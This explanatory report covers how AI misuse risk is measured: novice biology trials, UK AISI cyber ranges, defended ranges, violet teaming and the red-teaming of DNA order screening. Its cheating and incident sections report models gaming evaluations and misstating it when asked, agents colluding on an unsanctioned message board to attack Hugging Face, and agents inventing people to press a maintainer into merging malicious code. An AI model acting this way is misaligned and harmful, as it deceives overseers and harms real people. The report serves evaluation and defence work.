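The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to new models from the three companies as they were released, but GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. By the time the results were published in February 2026, leading developers had already replaced the models used in the trial.

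Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check what benchmark scores mean. If novices using a model that scored 80% on a benchmark gained little in the laboratory, a developer would have less reason to worry about the next model with a similar score. Finding people who can organise hundreds of laboratory sessions is harder than finding the money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate of $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark.

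The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the Active Site trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the trial's design.

### What developers did with the evidence

Developers strengthened their safeguards before laboratory results were available. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own novice trials contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. That model was already in use when the Active Site trial began. Lee and colleagues write that high scores on biology tests have also led to stricter protections for some models.

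As long as models scored below experts on benchmarks, a developer could cite the scores as a reason not to worry. Once models overtook the experts, the scores were no longer reassuring, but they did not prove that novices could build weapons either. Anthropic's decision makes sense as a precaution given this uncertainty. The Active Site result does not show that the decision was a mistake, since Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate.

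The result made forecasters slightly less worried. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a future trial were to find that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. They evidently thought the risk depended on more than novices' laboratory skill.

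METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to build and refine. If a trial after release shows more uplift than expected, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still tighten its filters. A company that publishes the model's weights needs the evidence before release, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

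## UK cyberattack simulations compared with attacks in the world

In cybersecurity, testers can let an AI model try to take over a network built for the test, whereas a biology trial has to stop well short of a real attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack without human help. Real cyberattacks are also common enough to compare with the results.

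### How the ranges work

AISI first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of characters. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these challenges were unrealistic and too simple, and that they poorly represented how defenders monitor systems. They were also becoming too easy. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

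Each challenge tests a particular skill, but an intruder in a company's network has to combine many. The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from one machine to another and take sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

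The model chooses a command, runs it and reads the result before choosing the next. A run can use up to 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring scheme for The Last Ones that groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one the model reaches. Partial credit lets testers compare models that never finish, but a real intruder who completes 22 of the 32 steps might leave with nothing of value.

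### Results in spring 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then tested a newer version of the model, which was the first to complete both ranges.

| Model | AISI published the result in | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 runs | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs | Never |
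| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. That version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The difference between three and six successes in ten runs could easily be due to chance, but the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

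AISI measures the longer trend with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It measures length by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute reported that its estimate of the doubling time had fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The yearly growth follows from the doubling time:

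growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The horizon becomes 2.8 times as long in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not measure by how much, because both models succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more. AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, so its results understate what a model can do with more tokens.

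Both ranges were easier to attack than a real company's network in important ways. AISI gave the model initial access to the network, so it did not have to break in from outside. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

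### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

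The models had a connection to the network but no account on it. They had to work out for themselves how to take administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division, which the company kept separate from its other divisions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

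This result is much stronger evidence of attacking ability than The Last Ones, where a model could succeed by recognising weaknesses AISI had planted. It is also relevant to OpenAI's safety framework. One way for a model to reach the framework's "Critical" level is to be able to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

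However, some features of the test favoured the attacker. AISI switched off a Windows protection for passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the security updates issued since September 2026. AISI meant the models to break into the company's outer machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services without doing so. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, did not rely on cloud services. OpenAI's safeguards were also off.

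Zero Energy had software on each machine that automatically detects and blocks attacks, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or responded to the intrusion. AISI's results on these three ranges therefore don't show how a model would do against a live blue team.

### What changes when somebody defends the network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated attacks with and without AI defenders. They tested three setups: one defender at a junction in the network, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with full control of all the machines. The defenders repaired weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded during the attack.

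On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacking agent captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. In a military intelligence exercise, the defender reduced the number of captured machines from 16 to zero. On a simulated company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

On the company network, the weaker defender, a small model called alias2-mini, noticed the attacker ten times faster than the frontier model did, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, so the faster detection did not help without a competent response.

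These results suggest that scores on undefended ranges can greatly overstate an attacker's chances. However, most of the researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The sessions on the 6- and 30-machine networks also lasted only 60 minutes, and a patient attacker might do better. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier contest between AI attackers and defenders in which neither side had a statistically significant advantage.

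Human blue teams also vary in how well they detect attacks. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests by the US government's cybersecurity agency on two organisations that run essential services. The red teams gained extensive control at both. Security staff at one organisation detected and contained the first intrusion, but staff at the other detected nothing. A range with an excellent blue team would be a poor model of the second organisation, while The Last Ones may be a reasonable one.

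Alarms matter most if models are bad at avoiding them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded on all of the company's network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. That doesn't necessarily conflict with its success on Zero Energy, where some protections were off, but it is a reason not to assume that the model can break into any target.

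RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends adding active defenders to tests. AISI said in April 2026 that it was planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

### Cheating

A model can also do well in a test by breaking the test's rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope action as a shortcut to a goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI checked an AI monitor against examples of cheating that people had found, then used it to read the full record of each cybersecurity test.

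All five models that AISI tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts.

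When asked about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not always reveal the cheating either. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, while others cheated without discussing the action.

AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no published score includes a successful cheat. This review partly protects against inflated scores, but reviewers can miss a subtle cheat. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

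Some ways of cheating on a test show more hacking skill than others. A model that finds a published solution online shows little, while one that breaks into the tester's computers shows an ability that a real attacker would value, even though neither has done the assigned task.

### Tests that reached real computers

In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

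The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test was far more serious. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how OpenAI scored the test. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

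AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

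In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

The agents in this incident were trying to complete the task. In some runs, faulty instructions had led them to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, but the behaviour also occurred in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use to downloading tools. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover it until 28 July because it had no real-time monitoring of the runs. AISI then stopped everything within about an hour.

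AISI has since decided to restrict internet access, monitor ranges in real time and check that each task has a legitimate solution. These measures make the simulations somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker can use the internet freely. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reported that a private testing company also disclosed that models had exploited systems on the open internet, so the problem was not limited to one laboratory.

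Both July incidents also suggest that test runs may not be statistically independent. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had created. RAND likewise saw a model exploit another model's progress. If agents can help each other, ten successful runs are weaker evidence than ten independent successes would be.

### From a test score to a risk

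Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) offers a way to connect test results to risk. The researchers collected typical attack chains, the sequences of stages in an attack, starting with research on the target. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of past incidents. In each chain they looked for bottlenecks, stages that are especially hard for the attacker and so give defenders a good chance to intervene. They also asked experts to estimate the relative costs of the stages in past attacks.

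AI may enable many more people to carry out an attack if it makes a bottleneck easier, whereas making an already easy stage easier leaves the attack about as difficult as before. A high score on a test of an easy stage is therefore less worrying than a moderate score on a test of a bottleneck.

Quantitative risk models put numbers on the chain. For an attack with three stages:

successful attacks = attempts × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

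Each *p* is the chance that an attacker who has completed the earlier stages will complete the next one. Multiplying the result by the average damage from a successful attack gives the expected damage.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 100 attempts a year to steal data from companies. Each attempt has a 0.5 chance of getting into the network, a 0.2 chance of then reaching the machine that holds the data, and a 0.5 chance of then getting the data out. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so five succeed each year.

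| Invented situation | Attempts a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| AI raises the second stage from 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Defenders also stop three in four attacks that would have succeeded | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Attackers make ten times as many attempts | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |

The second stage limits the number of successful attacks the most. Making it certain to succeed would multiply that number by five, whereas making either of the other stages certain would only double it. Better defence cancels AI's improvement to the second stage, but the number of successful attacks still rises tenfold if AI also makes attempts easy enough to repeat. Defenders would have to stop 39 out of every 40 attacks that would otherwise succeed to get back to five a year.

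Cyber ranges can supply only some of these numbers. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, but AISI had already let it into the network and nobody was trying to stop it. The result is therefore an estimate for the middle of an attack chain, on one small network. Zero Energy also provides a computing cost of $168 for a typical run. That would be a minor expense for most criminals, though they would still need a capable model without working safeguards.

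Cyber ranges cannot measure how many people will attempt an attack or how often defenders will stop them. Risk modellers have to estimate both from past incidents and expert opinion, and the errors multiply. If each of the three chances could be half or twice its estimated value, the result could be anywhere from an eighth to eight times the estimate.

### The attacks of 2026

AI agents were attacking real organisations before AI models completed the simulated attacks on AISI's cyber ranges. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations. AI did roughly 80% to 90% of the work.

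On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed for red teams, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

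This record resembles the last row of the invented example more than the second. The cost and number of attempts apparently changed more than the difficulty of the attacks that succeeded. Nothing in the NCSC's account resembles Astra's research on Zero Energy. However, the agency did not give a figure for the rise, and some of it could be due to organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

Earlier in November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, which he expected to come from old vulnerabilities that AI could now find and exploit on a huge scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Defenders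 had begun using models such as Mythos Preview to find weaknesses before attackers did. The two reports are compatible if attackers were mostly trying old methods more often and had so far made little use of the newly discovered flaws.

The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. It based this judgement on incidents, and nobody ran a controlled comparison of defences. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Whitehouse (2026), advised organisations in *CTO at NCSC Summary* to know which of their systems are open to attack and to keep that number small. He also warned that organisations without strong operational discipline risked being overwhelmed by the volume.

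In the invented example, if better basic security reduced the chance of getting into a network from 0.5 to 0.05, it would cancel the tenfold rise in attempts and bring successful attacks back to five a year. Routine repairs could therefore matter more than a blue team that is excellent at catching intruders once they are inside, though the two work best together.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's tone became more urgent. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the advice included exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

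Open-weight models partly determine how long organisations have to prepare, because criminals can run them without a developer's filters or account bans. AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber ranges as Claude Opus 4.5, which had never completed The Last Ones. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months previously. If the gap stays that small, criminals could have access in the first half of 2027 to an open-weight model capable of completing Zero Energy.

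## The violet teaming proposal and the repair of DNA synthesis screening

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to repair their systems faster after AI models had broken into a hardened test network. In March 2023, Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, had proposed violet teaming, which would help defenders before a developer releases a model. In a similar, well-documented biology project, Microsoft researchers used AI to find a gap in the software that screens DNA orders, then worked with suppliers to close it.

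### Defending institutions as well as models

That month, Ovadya, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, told Marketplace that traditional red teaming mostly tries to protect the system itself (*GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*). But GPT-4 could also affect public institutions and public goods such as trust, which need their own defences.

Suppose a government office asks the public to comment on a proposed rule, and a lobbyist uses a chatbot to write 10,000 comments that sound like different people. Each comment is harmless by itself and contains nothing a misuse filter would block, but the office can no longer tell what the public thinks. A red team that looked only for forbidden answers would miss the problem. A violet team would begin by asking how the chatbot could harm the office, then help the office use the same chatbot as a defence, for instance to find comments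 that repeat one argument in different words.

Ovadya wanted developers to give the people building such tools access to the model, and to do as much of this work as possible before release. Many people were calling for AI companies to slow down, but Ovadya thought the companies lacked the economic incentives to do so, and that the practical alternative was to make society more resilient quickly.

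### Titus and Russell's wider version

Five months later, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (Titus and Russell, 2023) developed the proposal into a general method. A violet team combines red and blue teaming, and considers public benefit from the start of the design. It works at the "sociotechnical" level, where hardware and software interact with human psychology and social organisation. Depending on the system, this could mean studying how a biology laboratory operates or how a whole population behaves. The work never finishes, because people keep finding new uses for a system after its release.

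Titus and Russell's most concrete proposals are about biotechnology. An AI model that designs DNA or proteins would check its designs for danger while generating them, so that safety would not depend only on later checks by other people. They suggest judging such a model by whether it becomes more reliable at protein engineering while posing less risk of misuse than an unrestricted model. This is the closest they come to a measure of success, and it applies to only one kind of tool.

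They count very different work as violet teaming. Their examples include a US military research programme on making models resist deception and a technique that makes a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. They also write that the European Commission's proposed AI rules put violet teaming's aims into policy. The first two examples protect a model, which is ordinary blue-team work, and the third is a proposed law. None of them identifies a threat to an institution and then tests a defence against it. If all three qualify, the term seems to cover almost any AI safety work.

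Titus acknowledged part of the problem in October 2023, telling the US National Academies that the methods needed to quantify the opportunity costs "don't exist today". The same talk set the goal of maximising benefit while minimising risk. A team usually can't do both at once, so it has to decide how much weight to give to harm:

net value of a release = expected benefit − *w* × expected harm

Two teams could agree on the benefit and the harm but still disagree about the release because they chose different values of *w*, and better measurement would not settle that disagreement.

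Titus has not used the term "violet teaming" consistently either. Donkor, Walsh and Titus (2024), in *Computing in the Life Sciences*, list it beside red and blue teaming as if it were a separate technique.

### Colour teams and whole-system red teaming

An earlier scheme, set out in *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021), adapted its team colours from information security. A yellow team builds the model, a red team attacks it and a blue team proposes defences. Three mixed teams spread what these teams learn. An orange team teaches the builders about attacks, a purple team turns successful attacks into defences, and a green team builds the defences into the model. Unlike violet teaming, the scheme does not address outside institutions.

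The scheme is useful because it makes someone responsible for each job. It also requires a team to report any weakness it can't fix without making the model perform too poorly to a review board as a remaining risk. But everyone involved works on developing the model, and they protect the model itself. A chatbot could pass all their tests and still help the lobbyist mislead the government office.

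Majumdar and colleagues propose extending red teaming to the whole system around a model, rather than adding another colour of team. Their red teaming covers seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, and what other problems an AI solution might create. During design, it considers how people might cheat the system or rely on it too much. Once the system is running, it checks whether staff have received so many false alarms that they might ignore a real one. When the owner retires the system, the red team asks what will happen to the stored data and to the people who depended on the service.

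Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to study second-order effects, such as changes in users' behaviour and in people's jobs. Because several AI systems can share a flaw, they recommend centres that pass each report of a flaw to every organisation the flaw may affect. They admit that companies would have to reorganise to do this, that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI, and that the field still needs tools for tracing risks across a whole system.

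This plan covers much of what Titus and Russell want, and is clearer about what to do and when. Unlike Ovadya's definition, it doesn't require the AI system to help with the defence. That requirement makes sense when AI produces more material than people can read. In other cases a simpler defence may work better, such as the government office asking commenters to verify their identity. A developer acting as a violet team would have a financial reason to overlook such options, because every AI defence it recommends could bring it a new customer.

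### Telling violet from purple

A purple team can judge its work by attacking the repaired system again. A violet team also has to find out whether the institution is better off, and the two measures can disagree. Take a bank whose customers receive scam messages:

scams that reach customers = scams sent × (1 − share blocked)

Suppose criminals send 10,000 scam messages a month and the bank blocks 90% of them, so 1,000 get through. A new AI model then lets the criminals send 50,000 a month and helps the bank improve its filter to block 95%. The filter has improved by a purple team's measure, because its miss rate has halved. But 2,500 scams now reach customers each month, and the bank would have to block 98% to get back to 1,000.

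When attackers gain more than defenders in this way, early access only partly solves the problem. It lets the bank install a better filter before the criminals get the model, but the customers are still worse off once the criminals have it. The developer would have to restrict what the model does for criminals, delay the release or accept the harm. Neither Ovadya's definition nor Titus and Russell's method includes a rule for choosing between these options. Early access also helps only institutions with the staff to use it, which a large bank is much more likely to have than a village council. Developers have since tried early access on a large scale, most notably in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

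Somebody also has to decide which institutions to protect. A developer making that decision alone might favour those that buy its products or could regulate it. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events, examines whose interests red teaming protects, who gets to define a problem, and whether the public is something to secure or merely a resource to use.

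Ovadya proposes that citizens' assemblies help decide where to set limits and what a company should release, rather than leaving such decisions to companies or giving everyone the technology and hoping they can defend themselves. A citizens' assembly is a randomly chosen, representative group of people who are paid to study a question and make recommendations. Following Ovadya's advice, Meta ran small pilots in five countries on how Facebook should treat climate misinformation. However, an assembly is a weak check on a company if it exists only while that company wants it. Twitter had agreed to try something similar, but then laid off nearly everyone working on it with Ovadya.

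### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

Scientists who design a protein on a computer usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company, then put the DNA into cells, which make the protein. The company's software compares each order with sequences from known toxins and disease-causing organisms, and staff check that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the ordering step is a good place for a safeguard because a dangerous design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

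The software relies mainly on similarity, because an order that closely resembles a known toxin may well encode something toxic and so deserves a closer look. AI tools for designing proteins make similarity a less reliable guide, because they can propose a sequence that looks unfamiliar but may still do the same thing as the toxin. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. These are specialised, freely available tools, not chatbots.

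In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity when he asked a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, whether AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening software would miss it. They generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin as computer files. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run the files through their screening software, which did not detect them. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, tested 10,000 variants and found that almost all of them passed, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

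A US government biosecurity official called this gap the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have no time to prepare for. Microsoft concedes the comparison is imperfect, because nobody was exploiting the gap. Wittmann said the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two.

### Detection before and after the repair

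A repair that recognises rewritten ricin might fail on every other toxin, so the researchers expanded the test to 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for four screening programs. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* gives the number of variants as roughly 76,000.

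Before the repair, the programs flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but varied greatly on the rewritten ones. According to Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, two did fairly well, one was mixed and one let most of the variants through. The makers of three of the programs then updated them.

| Test | What the software screened | Share flagged |
|---|---|---:|
| First test, 2023 | Thousands of variants of ricin | Almost none |
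| Larger test, before the repair | Variants of 72 proteins, one weak program | About 23% |
| Larger test, after the repair | All variants, average across programs | 72% |
| Larger test, after the repair | Variants most likely to work | About 97% |

The 23% and 72% figures come from Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives the 97% figure, which matches the Science News report that about 3% escaped. The last two rows describe different groups of variants, so they are not inconsistent. The researchers used software to predict each variant's shape, then scored how reliable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original protein's. Variants with high scores on both are the most likely to be toxic.

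Many of the other variants would probably not work. According to Schneier, the programs generally did not flag a group of variants that were unlikely to fold into the right shape. Missing a harmless variant matters little, whereas every unnecessary alarm takes up a supplier's time and may delay legitimate research. False alarms are already a problem. *Red-teaming as an imperative* cites a test of BLAST, the leading tool for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to something dangerous. The 97% figure is therefore a better measure of the repair than the 72%, if the predicted shapes are a good guide to which variants work.

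The researchers ran the old and new versions of the software on the same variants, which makes the comparison fair, but the results are weaker evidence of how the repaired software would do against newer design tools. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and took part in the study, pointed out in October 2025 that the study's design tools were already two years old. He would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

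The team has since given the four repaired programs a harder test, reported in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The team still concluded that defenders urgently need other ways of screening.

### Would the variants have worked?

The 76,000 proteins were never made, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, called laboratory work an important reality check. But making the proteins might violate international treaties against developing biological weapons.

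A second team, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), avoided this problem by using harmless proteins as substitutes. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, they had AI tools rewrite these proteins, then tested in a laboratory whether the new versions still worked. Some variants had lost the original protein's activity even though their predicted shape was close to the original's. The team concluded that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection.

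This result considerably reduces the danger that the first study implied. It also weakens the 97% figure, because a protein's predicted shape is an uncertain guide to what it does. Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent, but they had no obvious reason to play down their own discovery. The main weakness of *Experimental evaluation* is its age, since a revised abstract limits the conclusion to common design models in use in early 2024, and later models may do better.

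A variant predicted to work would still be far from a weapon. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but stressed that producing enough of a working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. Some designs might be impossible to make in useful amounts. The Paraphrase Project tested one safeguard near the end of a long chain of steps and did not estimate how likely anyone was to complete the others.

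### Deciding who may know

The team had a fix within weeks but spent 18 months to two years working out how to publish the discovery responsibly. Suppliers needed to know about the gap, and other scientists needed enough detail to check the work, but the same details could help someone get a dangerous order past the screening software.

Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and borrowed their procedure for software flaws. A small emergency response group, including people who make and use screening software, kept the discovery confidential while it developed repairs. In about July 2024, the group disclosed the gap and the repair together to suppliers worldwide, so they could act at once. It did this through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body with more than 40 members in 10 countries. The process resembles the coordinated reporting system that Majumdar and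 colleagues recommend for AI flaws.

Publishing the work was harder. Some experts told the team that defenders can't prepare without full information, while others said the possible consequences were too grave to share anything. In December 2024, the team released a preliminary paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, which left out much of the detail. The Tech reports that the journal *Science* rejected the first version it received because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study.

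The team then asked of each piece of information whether publishing it would increase the risk, given what anyone could already find or do. This test allowed them to put much of the missing detail back into the *Science* paper. They sorted what remained into three tiers:

| Tier | Restricted material | Why the team restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rewritten sequences | They would save a malicious user some work |
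| 2 | The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | They would also reveal which ones escaped |
| 3 | The code | It would give the user the whole method ready-made |

IBBIS reviews requests for this material. Applicants generally need a reason for wanting the data and either a connection to a recognised institution or a good explanation for not having one. When IBBIS refuses a request, it gives its reasons, and the applicant can challenge them. Horvitz endowed the work so that it can continue indefinitely. *Science* had never before published a paper under such an arrangement.

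A few years before the Paraphrase paper, another team used an AI model to propose 40,000 molecules with the properties of nerve agents in less than six hours. They published a warning and withheld the chemical structures, which was prudent but gave defenders little to work with. Alexanian said that biologists who had committed themselves to responsible protein design found the Paraphrase paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained real data.

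Tiered access still depends on IBBIS judging people correctly, and an approved scientist could leak the files. It also can't stop a skilled person from repeating the study with public tools. The team accepted this. Beal saw no point in shutting out people who already had the skills to reproduce the work, and no reason to make it easy for anyone else.

### What better software leaves unprotected

Microsoft calls the project red teaming, but it fits Ovadya's definition of violet teaming better than most of Titus and Russell's examples do. The researchers identified a threat to public health from AI design tools, and used those tools' output to improve a safeguard shared by many companies. The project fits the definition less well in that the tools were already public, so defenders had no head start, and in that its main result was a detection rate, which is a purple team's measure.

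The benefit to public health would be very hard to measure. Twist has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and Diggans thinks the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA may be close to zero. Rare attempts are reassuring, but they also mean years could pass before anyone could tell whether the repair had prevented an attack. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy worries that attention to software flaws distracts from the larger danger of secret government weapons programmes. A state with its own laboratories may not need to order DNA from a commercial supplier.

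Specialists disagree about where to add further protection. Jaime Yassif of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative wants safeguards inside the AI design tools, much as Titus and Russell proposed. Wittmann wants them mainly in the wider system, because a tool that can design a useful protein can also design a harmful one, and nobody can tell the two apart at a glance the way they might with pictures. Wittmann's argument is stronger for tools that people can download, since a user may be able to remove a built-in check. But a check inside the tool could stop careless users, and suppliers can screen as well.

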